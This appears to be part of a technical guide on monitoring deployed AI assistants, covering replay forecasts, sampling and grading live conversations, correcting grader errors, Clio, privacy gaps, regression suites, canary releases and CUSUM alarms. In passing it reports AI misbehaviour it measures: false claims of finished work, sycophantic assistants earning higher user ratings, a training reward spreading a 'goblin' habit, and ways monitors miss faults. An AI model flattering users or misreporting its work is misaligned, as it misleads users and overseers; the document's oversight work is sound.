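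Most outsiders also cannot read a model's full chain of thought. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis, which included more models than the paper's, leaving out the chain of thought raised the average error for misalignment only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. A grader can often tell from an answer that it is wrong, but can seldom tell that the model doubted it.

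A public collection also lets researchers compare different companies' models on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. The resulting ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, for the 11 models that appeared in both. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

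### What replay misses

Replay stops after one response, so it cannot show how users would react. Suppose a new refund assistant offers a voucher whenever a customer sounds annoyed. Each offer may look reasonable, but customers could learn to complain until they receive one. Replay can start late in a long conversation, but the old model wrote the earlier replies. If the new model gradually encourages users' false beliefs, replay might miss it because the old model's replies had not encouraged them. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. However, they were forecasting average rates, which may barely reflect a harm that develops only in a few long conversations.

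Random samples seldom contain rare disasters. This problem limits smaller operators much more than OpenAI, because they have fewer conversations to replay. With 2,000 stored conversations, a team would expect to see about 20 examples of a fault that affects 1% of responses, enough for a rough estimate, but almost certainly none of a fault that affects one response in 100,000. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards (explained in the section on sampling and grading).

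Replaying past conversations cannot show how often people will use a new ability, because no past traffic exists for it. A developer replaying conversations from before April 2025, for example, could not have predicted the jump in image requests that followed ChatGPT's new image tools. Developers can write test requests for a new ability, but they must guess how often people will make them.

### Forecasts since the study

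OpenAI included experimental forecasts in its system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. In the GPT-5.6 card of July 2026, it forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol would differ from GPT-5.5 in ordinary ChatGPT use. Four of the predicted differences were statistically significant, including a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and a fall of about 30% in false claims of finished work. OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold for each category and did not correct for the number of comparisons. If it tracked about 20 categories, as in the earlier study, chance alone would produce about two significant differences on average, even if the models were equally safe.

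The GPT-5.6 card reports that OpenAI could not check whether the GPT-5.5 forecasts had come true, because it had changed its replay software so much that the forecasts and the later production rates were no longer comparable. OpenAI promised to make such checks a priority. It also tested the new software by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations, and the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. This shows that the replay environment had become fairly faithful, but not that OpenAI could predict a new model's effects on its users. To check old forecasts after such a change, a developer could keep the old software running until the results are in, or replay the original sample with the new software.

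OpenAI has not published replay forecasts for every later release. The contents list of the September 2026 GPT-6 Astra card includes a forecast for internal coding work but none for ChatGPT conversations, and the card's account of the coding forecast does not revisit July's predictions. The model safety chapters in two October documents, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), list tests with challenging prompts but no replay forecasts of disallowed content.

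None of these publications describes a replay programme at another developer. Williams and colleagues encourage other companies to measure how well public conversations predict their own models' faults, partly because WildChat contains conversations with older ChatGPT models and may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models.

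## Sampling and grading live conversations

An operator can check a replay forecast against real conversations only after release. If there are millions of conversations a week, people can't read them all, so the operator grades a sample to estimate prevalence, the share of production responses that show a given fault.

### The population and the unit

The team first has to decide which conversations the estimate should describe, such as all those that customers had with the refund assistant last week. It also has to decide what to count. Williams and colleagues report faults per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply by the model. A team could instead report the share of conversations or users affected.

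Suppose 50 customers have 100 conversations with the refund assistant. Ninety of these contain 2 replies each and ten contain 32 each, for a total of 500 replies. The assistant gives two wrong replies in each of five long conversations, which belong to two customers. The fault affects 2% of replies, 5% of conversations and 4% of customers.

The sampling method has to match the unit being measured. If the team graded one random reply from each conversation, it would expect a fault rate of only 0.3%, because each reply in a long conversation is less likely to be chosen than one in a short conversation. To estimate the share of faulty replies, the team should sample from a list of all 500 replies, or weight each chosen reply by the number of replies in its conversation.

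### Random, stratified and risk-weighted samples

In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the share of sampled conversations with a fault estimates the fault's prevalence. For rare faults, precision depends mainly on how many the team finds. After k faults, the standard error is about 1/√k of the estimate, so with 100 faults it is about 10% of the estimate. If one conversation in 1,000 has the fault, the team would need to grade about 100,000 conversations to find 100. If the team finds none, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the prevalence.

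Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. This guarantees enough conversations from small groups, such as speakers of a less common language. The estimate weights each group by its size:

p̂ = Σ W_h p̂_h

W_h is group h's share of all traffic, and p̂_h is the fault rate in the sample from that group.

Risk-weighted sampling gives suspicious conversations a higher chance of selection. If conversation i had a chance π_i of entering the sample, it represents 1/π_i conversations:

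p̂ = (1/N) × Σ y_i/π_i

N is the total number of conversations, the sum covers those in the sample, and y_i is 1 if conversation i has the fault and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the refund assistant has 100,000 conversations in a week, and an automatic classifier flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers read 500 flagged conversations and 500 unflagged ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 99,000 |
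| Reviewed | 500 | 500 |
| Faults found | 200 | 5 |
| Conversations that each reviewed one represents | 2 | 198 |
| Estimated faults in all traffic | 400 | 990 |

The estimated prevalence is 1,390 in 100,000, or 1.39%. A team that reviewed only flagged conversations would find faults in 40% of them. If it assumed the unflagged ones had no faults, it would estimate a prevalence of 0.4% and miss more than two thirds of the faults. Pooling the 1,000 reviews without weights would give an estimate of 20.5%.

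The weighted estimate is correct on average, but it depends heavily on the five faults found in unflagged conversations, and one more would raise it by 0.2 percentage points. Its standard error is 0.44 points, compared with 0.37 for a simple random sample of 1,000. The team drew half its sample from the flagged 1% of traffic, which produced many examples of the fault but made the estimate less precise. Grading about 50 flagged and 950 unflagged conversations would have given the lowest standard error, 0.33 points.

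Risk weighting is more useful when the risk score catches most of the faults. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, and the riskiest 1% of traffic contains 90% of the cases. With the best split of grading between that 1% and the rest, the team needs about a sixth as many graded conversations as simple random sampling would need for the same precision. Every conversation must still have some chance of selection, because weights cannot correct for conversations that the team could never have chosen.

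### Correcting a grader's errors

Models usually do most of the grading, and people check part of it. Rao and colleagues say the right balance between automated and human-validated monitoring is one of the field's open questions.

A grader can miss faults or flag sound conversations. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound conversations that it passes. The flagged rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

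flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that statisticians have used since 1978, for example with imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader flags 1.2% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 80%. If its specificity is 99.5%, the true rate is 0.007/0.795, or 0.88%. If its specificity is 99%, the true rate is 0.002/0.79, or 0.25%. This half-point difference changes the estimate by a factor of 3.5 because nearly all conversations are sound, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false flags. At a specificity of 98.8%, false alarms alone would explain every flag.

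The team has to estimate specificity from human labels, which limits how precisely they can know it. If people label 1,000 conversations as sound and the grader has flagged five of them, the estimated specificity is 99.5%, with a 95% interval from about 98.8% to 99.8%. Across that interval, the estimated true rate runs from about 0.05% to 1.3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that also includes the uncertainty in sensitivity and the flagged rate.

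To measure sensitivity, people must also read conversations that the grader passed. If they look for faults only among flagged conversations, the grader will have caught every fault they find, and its sensitivity will appear to be 100%.

A grader's error rates can also depend on which model wrote the answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) summarises a grader's accuracy as J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect grader. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, J was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using the same error rates to correct both models' scores reversed the result and gave an interval that excluded the true difference. After a model update, a team should therefore collect new human labels before comparing the new prevalence with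 the old one.

### Combining many model grades with few human labels

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in 2023. It starts with a model's grades on a large sample and uses a small random sample, which people have also graded, to measure the model's average error:

estimate = flagged rate in the large sample − average of (model grade − human grade) in the small sample

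Each grade is 1 for a fault and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model flags 1.2% of a million conversations. People grade 5,000 others and find 45 faults (0.90%), while the model flags 62 of those 5,000 (1.24%). The model's rate there is 0.34 points too high, so the estimated fault rate is 1.20 − 0.34 = 0.86%.

A refined version, PPI++, uses a number λ to control how much the model's grades affect the result:

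estimate = human fault rate + λ × (flagged rate in the large sample − flagged rate in the small sample)

With λ = 0, the estimate ignores the model's grades, and with λ = 1 it is the original PPI estimate. The best value depends on how closely the model's grades follow the human ones. In the example it is about 0.6, which gives 0.90 + 0.6 × (1.20 − 1.24), or about 0.88%. The small sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of flagged conversations than the large one, so PPI++ lowers the human estimate a little.

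*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for these methods. The table applies them to a true rate of 0.88% and a grader with 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, assuming that people label a random sample and that model grades are practically unlimited.

| Method | Human labels needed for a standard error of 0.1 points |
|---|---|
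| Human labels only | 8,700 |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 10,000 |
| PPI | 6,700 |
| PPI++ | 4,700 |

In this example, correcting for the grader's sensitivity and specificity takes more human labels than ignoring the model. Lee and colleagues derive when this happens. By their formula, a grader that is right 99% of the time on both faulty and sound answers reduces the variance only if the true rate is between about 1% and 99%. They also tested seven model graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to do better than human labels alone.

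Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has lower variance than the correction in large samples, and that under their assumptions no method can improve on PPI++ for yes-or-no grades. More accurate model grades would help every method. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in only 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. The paper's method trains a classifier to predict where the model and people will agree, and uses the model's labels only for those comparisons.

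Unlike the older correction, PPI requires the human-labelled sample to resemble the traffic. Suppose the team reuses a set of conversations collected to study the grader, half of which contain faults. The grader misses 20% of the faulty half and wrongly flags 0.5% of the sound half, so its flagged rate for this set is 9.75 percentage points too low. PPI adds this to the 1.2% flagged rate in the traffic and gives an estimate of about 11%. The older correction still gives 0.88%, provided that the grader's error rates are the same in the reused set and the traffic.

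A similar problem arises if reviewers choose each new conversation based on what they found in earlier ones. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications of PPI to AI evaluation assume a fixed sampling scheme, though some recent extensions allow adaptive choices.

### When reviewers disagree

These methods treat human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues state this as an assumption, under which reviewers either agree or settle their disagreements through an agreed procedure.

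Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 conversations. Both find a fault in the same 12 conversations, the first reviewer alone finds faults in 8 others, and the second alone finds faults in another 10. They agree on 98.2% of the conversations, but mostly because faults are rare. They agree on only 12 of the 30 conversations in which at least one of them found a fault. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

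The estimate then depends heavily on how the team settles disagreements. Prevalence is 1.2% if both reviewers must see a fault and 3.0% if one is enough. A third reviewer can decide the 18 disputed cases, but the team should also read them for gaps in its definition. If the reviewers disagree about whether an answer that omits the return fee is wrong, the instructions need a rule for such answers. A new rule changes what is being measured, so the team should re-grade the old sample before it reports a trend.

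### Long records of agents' work

In an agent's long task, the serious error may be in only one step. If reviewers read ten random steps of a 300-step task, they have about a 3% chance of seeing that step.

Having a model grade every step creates the opposite problem. Even if the grader wrongly flags only one sound step in 1,000, it will flag about 26% of sound 300-step tasks at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). A team that wants to report the share of tasks with a fault therefore needs to measure the grader's error rates on whole tasks.

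A step can also look harmless out of context. Deleting a virtual machine, for example, is a serious fault if the user named a different one. The grader therefore needs the user's instructions and the relevant earlier steps. Summaries are a risky substitute for the full record. When Anthropic's staff checked 200 summaries written by Claude, 96% were accurate, but summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests.

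A practical design is to sample whole tasks, have a model search each one for suspicious steps, and have people review those steps in context. People should also read some tasks in which the model found nothing, since otherwise the team cannot tell how many faults the model misses. For the refund assistant, a program can also compare the refunds in the database with what the policy allows.

### Searching for faults nobody listed

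A grader can only look for faults that someone has defined. Anthropic built Clio to find patterns in conversations without a list of what to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Claude summarises an aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wants done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar summaries together.
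3. Claude writes a title and description for each group.
4. Claude arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad categories to specific ones, which analysts can browse.

Clio drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and Claude removes descriptions that contain private information. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the correct category. It correctly categorised 84% of artificial conversations on harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

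Clio can reveal misuse that isn't visible in any single conversation. In one case, it found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each conversation was acceptable by itself, but together they exposed a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic removed.

Anthropic also used Clio to look for errors in its safety classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was, and the team looked for groups of conversations where the classifiers disagreed with these ratings. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged people asking for advice on their own CVs and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. These findings depend on Claude's ratings, which the researchers treated as correct after finding a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings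 of 200 conversations.

Clio is poorly suited to finding rare faults because it is designed to find patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it may miss a single case of extreme misuse, and that finding no pattern does not prove none exists.

Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). That year it let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR use the tool for their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation and received only the combined results. Anthropic found that poorly worded questions could produce misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on the public WildChat conversations, but some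 questions that worked well there failed on Claude's traffic.

A question that presupposes a fault, such as what Claude did wrong in each conversation, is especially misleading because Claude will find something to criticise even when it behaved well. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) recommends offering an answer such as "nothing notable", or first selecting conversations with a separate classifier. It also warns that the tool's descriptions sometimes overstate safety problems, partly because the prompt encourages Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly. The size of a group of conversations described as having a problem is therefore a poor estimate of how common the problem is. A team that finds a possible fault this way still needs to define it and grade a proper sample.

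### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that did not show up as a failing test. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began to check for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not consider this especially alarming.

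The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI compared groups of users. ChatGPT offered several personalities, and the one called Nerdy produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. A simple random sample of 1,000 responses would include only about 25 Nerdy responses, whereas a stratified sample could include several hundred.

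According to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, mentions rose by 737% in the Quirky personality and by 64% in the default one compared with GPT-5.2, but fell in the Efficient and Professional personalities, so a user of either of those would have seen no sign of the problem.

OpenAI traced the habit to a reward used in training to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose almost as fast, in relative terms, without the prompt. OpenAI thinks that training on the model's own answers reinforced the habit, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5.

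OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a reward could spread a harmful habit in the same way. The goblin habit was unusually easy to measure because a program can count a word in every response, without a grader or a sample. A program can also compare the frequency of every word before and after a launch, so nobody has to suspect a particular word beforehand. With so many words to compare, the threshold for an alarm has to be strict to limit false alarms. People also have to check the results in context, since OpenAI found that most mentions of frogs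 were legitimate.

### What privacy removes from the sample

Privacy rules limit which conversations an estimate can describe. OpenAI's replay study and Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers both left out business accounts. The pilot's sample of Claude Code conversations came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

If a share s of conversations is available, the overall prevalence is:

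r = s × r_available + (1 − s) × r_missing

Suppose the team can study 70% of conversations and finds a fault rate of 0.9% in them. If the rate in the missing 30% is half as high, the overall rate is 0.77%. If it is three times as high, the overall rate is 1.44%. Grading more of the available conversations makes the 0.9% estimate more precise but provides no information about the rate in the missing 30%.

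The missing conversations could easily differ from the rest. Business customers may use longer documents and more tools, and people may opt out because they discuss sensitive subjects. If customers often delete a conversation after a bad answer, the remaining conversations will make the assistant look better than it is.

Other rules can have the opposite effect. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, quotes a clause in Anthropic's privacy policy about users who opt out of model training. The clause still allows the company to use their conversations to improve its models if its systems flag the conversations for safety review or the users report them. An evaluator who treated these conversations as typical of such users would overestimate how often their conversations go wrong.

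Missing data can also create false trends. Suppose the fault rate is 0.5% among casual users and 2% among professionals, and each group provides half of the available conversations. The measured rate is 1.25%. If half of the professionals then opt out, the measured rate falls to 1.0%, although the assistant has not changed.

If the team knows how many conversations of each kind exist, it can weight each group by its original share, as in stratified sampling. This corrects the estimate only if the remaining professionals resemble those who left. If the law and the users' agreements allow it, the team could also run an automatic grader on conversations that staff cannot read, and release only the totals. It would then need to check the grader on volunteers' conversations, which may not be typical either.

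Stronger privacy protection can make small faults harder to find. In 2025, limited access to conversations slowed Anthropic's search for the bugs in its serving software. After outside testers linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users per group. A higher minimum hides more detail about individual tools, but it also hides more of the uncommon problems. Safety investigations need different rules, so Clio's safety runs have no minimum group size, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts.

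### From a confirmed fault to a permanent test

A fault that reviewers confirm in production can become a test that every later version must pass. For example, the refund assistant might have promised a refund on a personalised mug, which the policy excludes.

1. Save the configuration and everything the model read, including the retrieved policy and the tools' outputs.
2. Run the case again several times to measure how often it fails.
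3. Replace names, order numbers and other private details, and check that the failure rate stays about the same.
4. Write a rule for grading. In this case, the assistant must not promise a refund and must explain the exclusion.
5. Add variations, such as an engraved ring, and cases that need the opposite answer, such as a plain mug.
6. Repair the system, then run all the cases and the existing suite.
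7. Add the fault to the list that graders look for in live conversations, to find out whether the repair works for real users.

Repeated runs matter because an intermittent fault can seem fixed when it passes a few runs by chance. If the old version fails the case 30% of the time, it will pass five runs in a row about 17% of the time, and ten in a row about 3% of the time. The suite also includes cases where a refund is proper, because a fix that made the assistant refuse every refund would pass a suite made only of improper requests.

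A suite built only from past failures is a misleading measure of how good a system is. Suppose an assistant has a 1% chance of failing each of 10,000 equally difficult requests. It fails about 100, and the team turns these into a suite. If the team then runs the same assistant on the suite once, it will fail about one case. The failure rate will seem to have fallen from 100% to 1%, even though the assistant hasn't changed. The effect is usually smaller in practice because real requests differ in difficulty. Still, any comparison with the old version should use fresh runs of it on the suite, not its original failures.

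Such a suite also reflects the weaknesses of older models, so its results can be misleading about real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to OpenAI's challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate of such answers in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses.

Past failures are still useful as a regression suite, because users have already run into them and would notice if they came back. To estimate how often a new version fails, the team needs a separate random sample of recent conversations, and should replace that sample as users' requests change.

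## Operational metrics, staged release and alarms

Operational metrics, the quantities that software records while a service runs, cover every request and are available within minutes, whereas grading conversations takes longer and covers only a sample. But these metrics don't directly show whether an answer was right, so a team has to know what besides correctness could have changed each metric.

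### What each signal can reveal

| Signal | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Outages, expired access keys, rejected requests | A wrong answer counts as a success if the software delivered it |
| Latency (waiting time) | Overloaded servers, agents stuck in loops | It also falls when a model thinks less and answers worse |
| Tokens used | Repeated work, needlessly long answers | It also rises when users bring harder tasks |
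| Tool failures | Broken or changed tools | A tool that returns a plausible wrong value has not failed |
| Retries | Answers that users reject | Some users want several versions to choose from |
| Refusals | Overcautious or weakened safeguards | The rate also depends on how many improper requests arrive |
| Abandoned sessions | Answers that drive users away | Satisfied users leave too |
| Human corrections | Wrong or incomplete answers | Users correct only the errors they notice |
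| Ratings | Faults that annoy users | Few users rate, and flattery can earn good ratings |

A metric can improve while the product gets worse. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, waits became shorter, so a team that watched only latency would have judged the change a success. Combining signals helps teams interpret a metric. If refusals double, the model may have changed or users may be sending more improper requests. A team can tell which by also sending a fixed set of requests every day.

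Ordinary monitoring software misses many faults in AI services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The false-alarm rate was also higher, at 11.0% against 3.8%. One typical monitor raised an alarm if more than 4% of calls failed within an hour. Such a rule catches timeouts and expired keys but misses fluent wrong answers, because those calls don't fail. It was often users who found invalid outputs. Part of the gap may be due to the services being new, since 45.9% of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from older ones.

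Users' follow-up messages are another source of evidence. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated only 0.6% of turns, but a language model found positive or negative sentiment in about 8%. Its labels matched human ones in 75% of checked cases. The researchers had to separate pasted error messages from the developers' own words, because the model often misclassified them as complaints. Conversations with negative sentiment averaged about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones, so unusually long conversations may signal trouble.

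Silence is harder to interpret. According to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of user messages contain positive feedback, since users often end the conversation once they are satisfied. A customer who leaves the refund assistant after one answer may have got what they needed or may have given up. The shop can learn more by checking whether the customer contacts it again about the same order. Complaints can also become more common just because conversations have become longer, since negative feedback is frequent in later turns (*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025).

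### Who rates and what they reward

Users choose whether to rate an answer, and their reasons for doing so affect the share of ratings that are positive. In the Claude data behind *Who's in Charge?* (2026), about 75% of ratings are positive, but the share of users who are satisfied could be higher or lower. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 customers are satisfied with the refund assistant, and 1% of satisfied customers and 3% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating. The shop receives 90 positive ratings and 30 negative ones, so 75% of ratings are positive even though 90% of customers are satisfied. If a redesigned button then doubles the share of satisfied customers who rate, positive ratings rise to 86% without any change in the answers.

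The second problem is that people may give higher ratings to assistants that agree with them, and collecting more ratings would not solve this. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created different assistants by varying one model's system prompt, then randomly assigned participants to them. In one study, 200 people discussed contested policies with an assistant, and in another, 198 people used one to improve their emails. They also measured each assistant's accuracy in a separate test in which a simulated user argued for wrong answers.

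| Assistant | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% |
| Told to agree and validate strongly | 8.7% |

Participants rated the most accurate assistant significantly lower than the others for respect and satisfaction. Their ratings of the other two did not differ significantly, even though one was much more accurate. The result shows that an assistant can earn good ratings while being very unreliable in other situations. It is not evidence that people prefer answers they know to be wrong, because the participants' own tasks gave them little chance to encounter the errors found in the separate test.

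People choosing between assistants can favour flattery too. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were no more likely than the others to say that their chosen assistant gave the most useful advice, but they more often felt that it understood them best.

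The same pattern appears in real use. *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which Claude might have distorted their beliefs, value judgements or actions. For beliefs, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation. High ratings are therefore weak evidence that a version is safe to release, though low ratings are useful for finding conversations to read.

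### Canary releases, A/B tests, soak periods and rollback

A canary release applies a change to a small share of traffic, the canary, and compares it with the rest, the control. It is best suited to frequent and obvious faults, such as crashes and failed requests, because it limits how many users they affect. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a new version that fails on 20% of requests receives 5% of traffic, so only 1% of all requests fail.

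The canary must be large enough to detect the fault in question. Suppose the refund tool normally fails in 2% of conversations. If a new version raises this to 20%, a few dozen conversations will usually reveal the problem. If it raises the rate to 3%, the canary needs about 1,750 conversations for an 80% chance of detecting the change, even with a much larger control group.

Google therefore recommends starting with a very small canary and the clearest signs of trouble, then enlarging it to evaluate subtler metrics. It also advises teams to

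- compare the canary with a control running at the same time, since users behave differently on weekdays and at weekends;
- include busy periods, because some faults occur only under heavy load;
- choose no more than about a dozen metrics, and test one change at a time;
- measure over periods no longer than the canary itself, so that earlier errors do not count against it.

The two groups can still affect each other. If a faulty canary overloads a database that both versions use, the control will also fail, and the comparison may show no difference. A fixed limit on the overall error rate guards against this.

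An A/B test uses a similar split to measure how a change affects users' behaviour, such as how often they retry, return or complete a purchase. Each user should stay with one version, because an answer from the new version could influence what they next ask the old one. A/B tests can detect small effects that no single conversation would reveal, but they can miss problems that the measured outcome doesn't reflect. For example, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after a favourable A/B test.

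In a soak period, a team holds a change at limited scale for a while before expanding it. This helps the team catch faults that take time to develop, such as a slow memory leak or an error in a monthly report. The 2026 bug in Claude Code affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a 30-minute trial could not have revealed it, however many users took part. Even in a longer trial, the team would still have had to examine resumed sessions separately.

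Rollback means restoring the previous version. It suits faults that began with a recent change, and engineers can do it before they understand the cause. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe Microsoft incidents, but only 7.6% of the fixes changed code. Chen and colleagues explain that engineers under time pressure prefer quick measures such as rollback. But restoring the refund assistant's old version would not recover money the new one had wrongly paid out, so a team should limit irreversible actions while a change is on trial. Rollback also fails if the host has retired the old model or an outside tool has changed.

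### How averages hide local faults

Suppose 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server, where the failure rate is 40% instead of the usual 10%. The overall rate rises by 0.008 × 30 = 0.24 percentage points, from 10% to 10.24%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 requests.

| | All requests | Requests to the faulty server |
|---|---|---|
| Number of requests | 10,000 | 80 |
| Failures expected at the usual rate | 1,000 | 8 |
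| Failures with the fault | 1,024 | 32 |
| Typical random variation in failures | ±30 | ±2.7 |

The 24 extra failures are about nine times the typical variation on the faulty server, but across all requests, chance often produces more than that. More traffic makes the overall rate more precise, but it does not remove real differences between days, which can easily exceed a quarter of a point.

To make the comparison, a team has to record each request's server, software version, region and type of user. It is also useful to record whether the session is new or resumed and which company's platform delivered the model. Anthropic reported that during the 2025 misrouting, the share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers peaked at 16% on its own service and 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock platform. A customer who sent the same tasks through both could have noticed the difference.

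If nobody knows which division matters, the distribution of failures among users can provide a clue. Suppose each user sends 20 requests, and 0.8% of users have all of theirs sent to the faulty server. Normally, about 0.24% of users see seven or more failures. With the fault, 0.84% do, so their share more than triples while the average number of failures per user hardly changes.

With many groups, some will look abnormal by chance, so each needs a stricter threshold. The faulty server in the example would still exceed it easily.

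### Why daily tests raise false alarms

Time has the same effect as extra groups. If nothing has changed, a daily test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of raising an alarm each day. The chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent days is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

With ten independent metrics, a team should expect about 15 false alarms a month, and it may soon start to ignore them.

Dividing the threshold by the number of tests would reduce the monthly chance of a false alarm for one metric to about 5%. But each day's test would then use a threshold of 0.17% and miss most small changes. Each test would also use only one day's data, although ten slightly bad days in a row are much stronger evidence of a problem than one.

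### A CUSUM chart step by step

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they justify an alarm. The team first estimates a metric's usual level μ and its daily standard deviation σ from a stable period. It converts each day's value x into standard deviations:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/σ

To watch for increases, it then updates a running total, starting from zero:

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

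The allowance k is usually half the size of the shift the team wants to catch. It makes the total C fall on ordinary days, though never below zero. The team investigates when C exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose the refund tool's failure rate is usually 2.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and the team sets k = 0.5 and h = 5. From day 4, a fault raises the underlying rate to about 2.2%.

| Day | Failure rate | y | C |
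|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9% | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.2% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.1% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 2.4% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 2.2% | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 2.1% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.3% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 11 | 2.3% | 1.5 | 5.5 (alarm) |

No single day was extreme, but the total crossed the threshold on the eighth day of the fault. The total was last zero on day 3, so the team should look first at changes made around day 4. The new failure rate is roughly μ + σk + σC/N, where N is the number of days since the total was zero. Here that gives 2.0 + 0.1 + 0.2 × 5.5/8, or about 2.24%.

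The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares charts with these settings to a simpler rule. The charts check for shifts in both directions, while the rule raises an alarm when one value is more than three standard deviations from normal.

| | CUSUM | Three-standard-deviation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average days between false alarms | 465 | 370 |
| Average days to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation | 10.4 | 43.9 |
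| Average days to detect a shift of 3 standard deviations | 2.6 | 2.0 |

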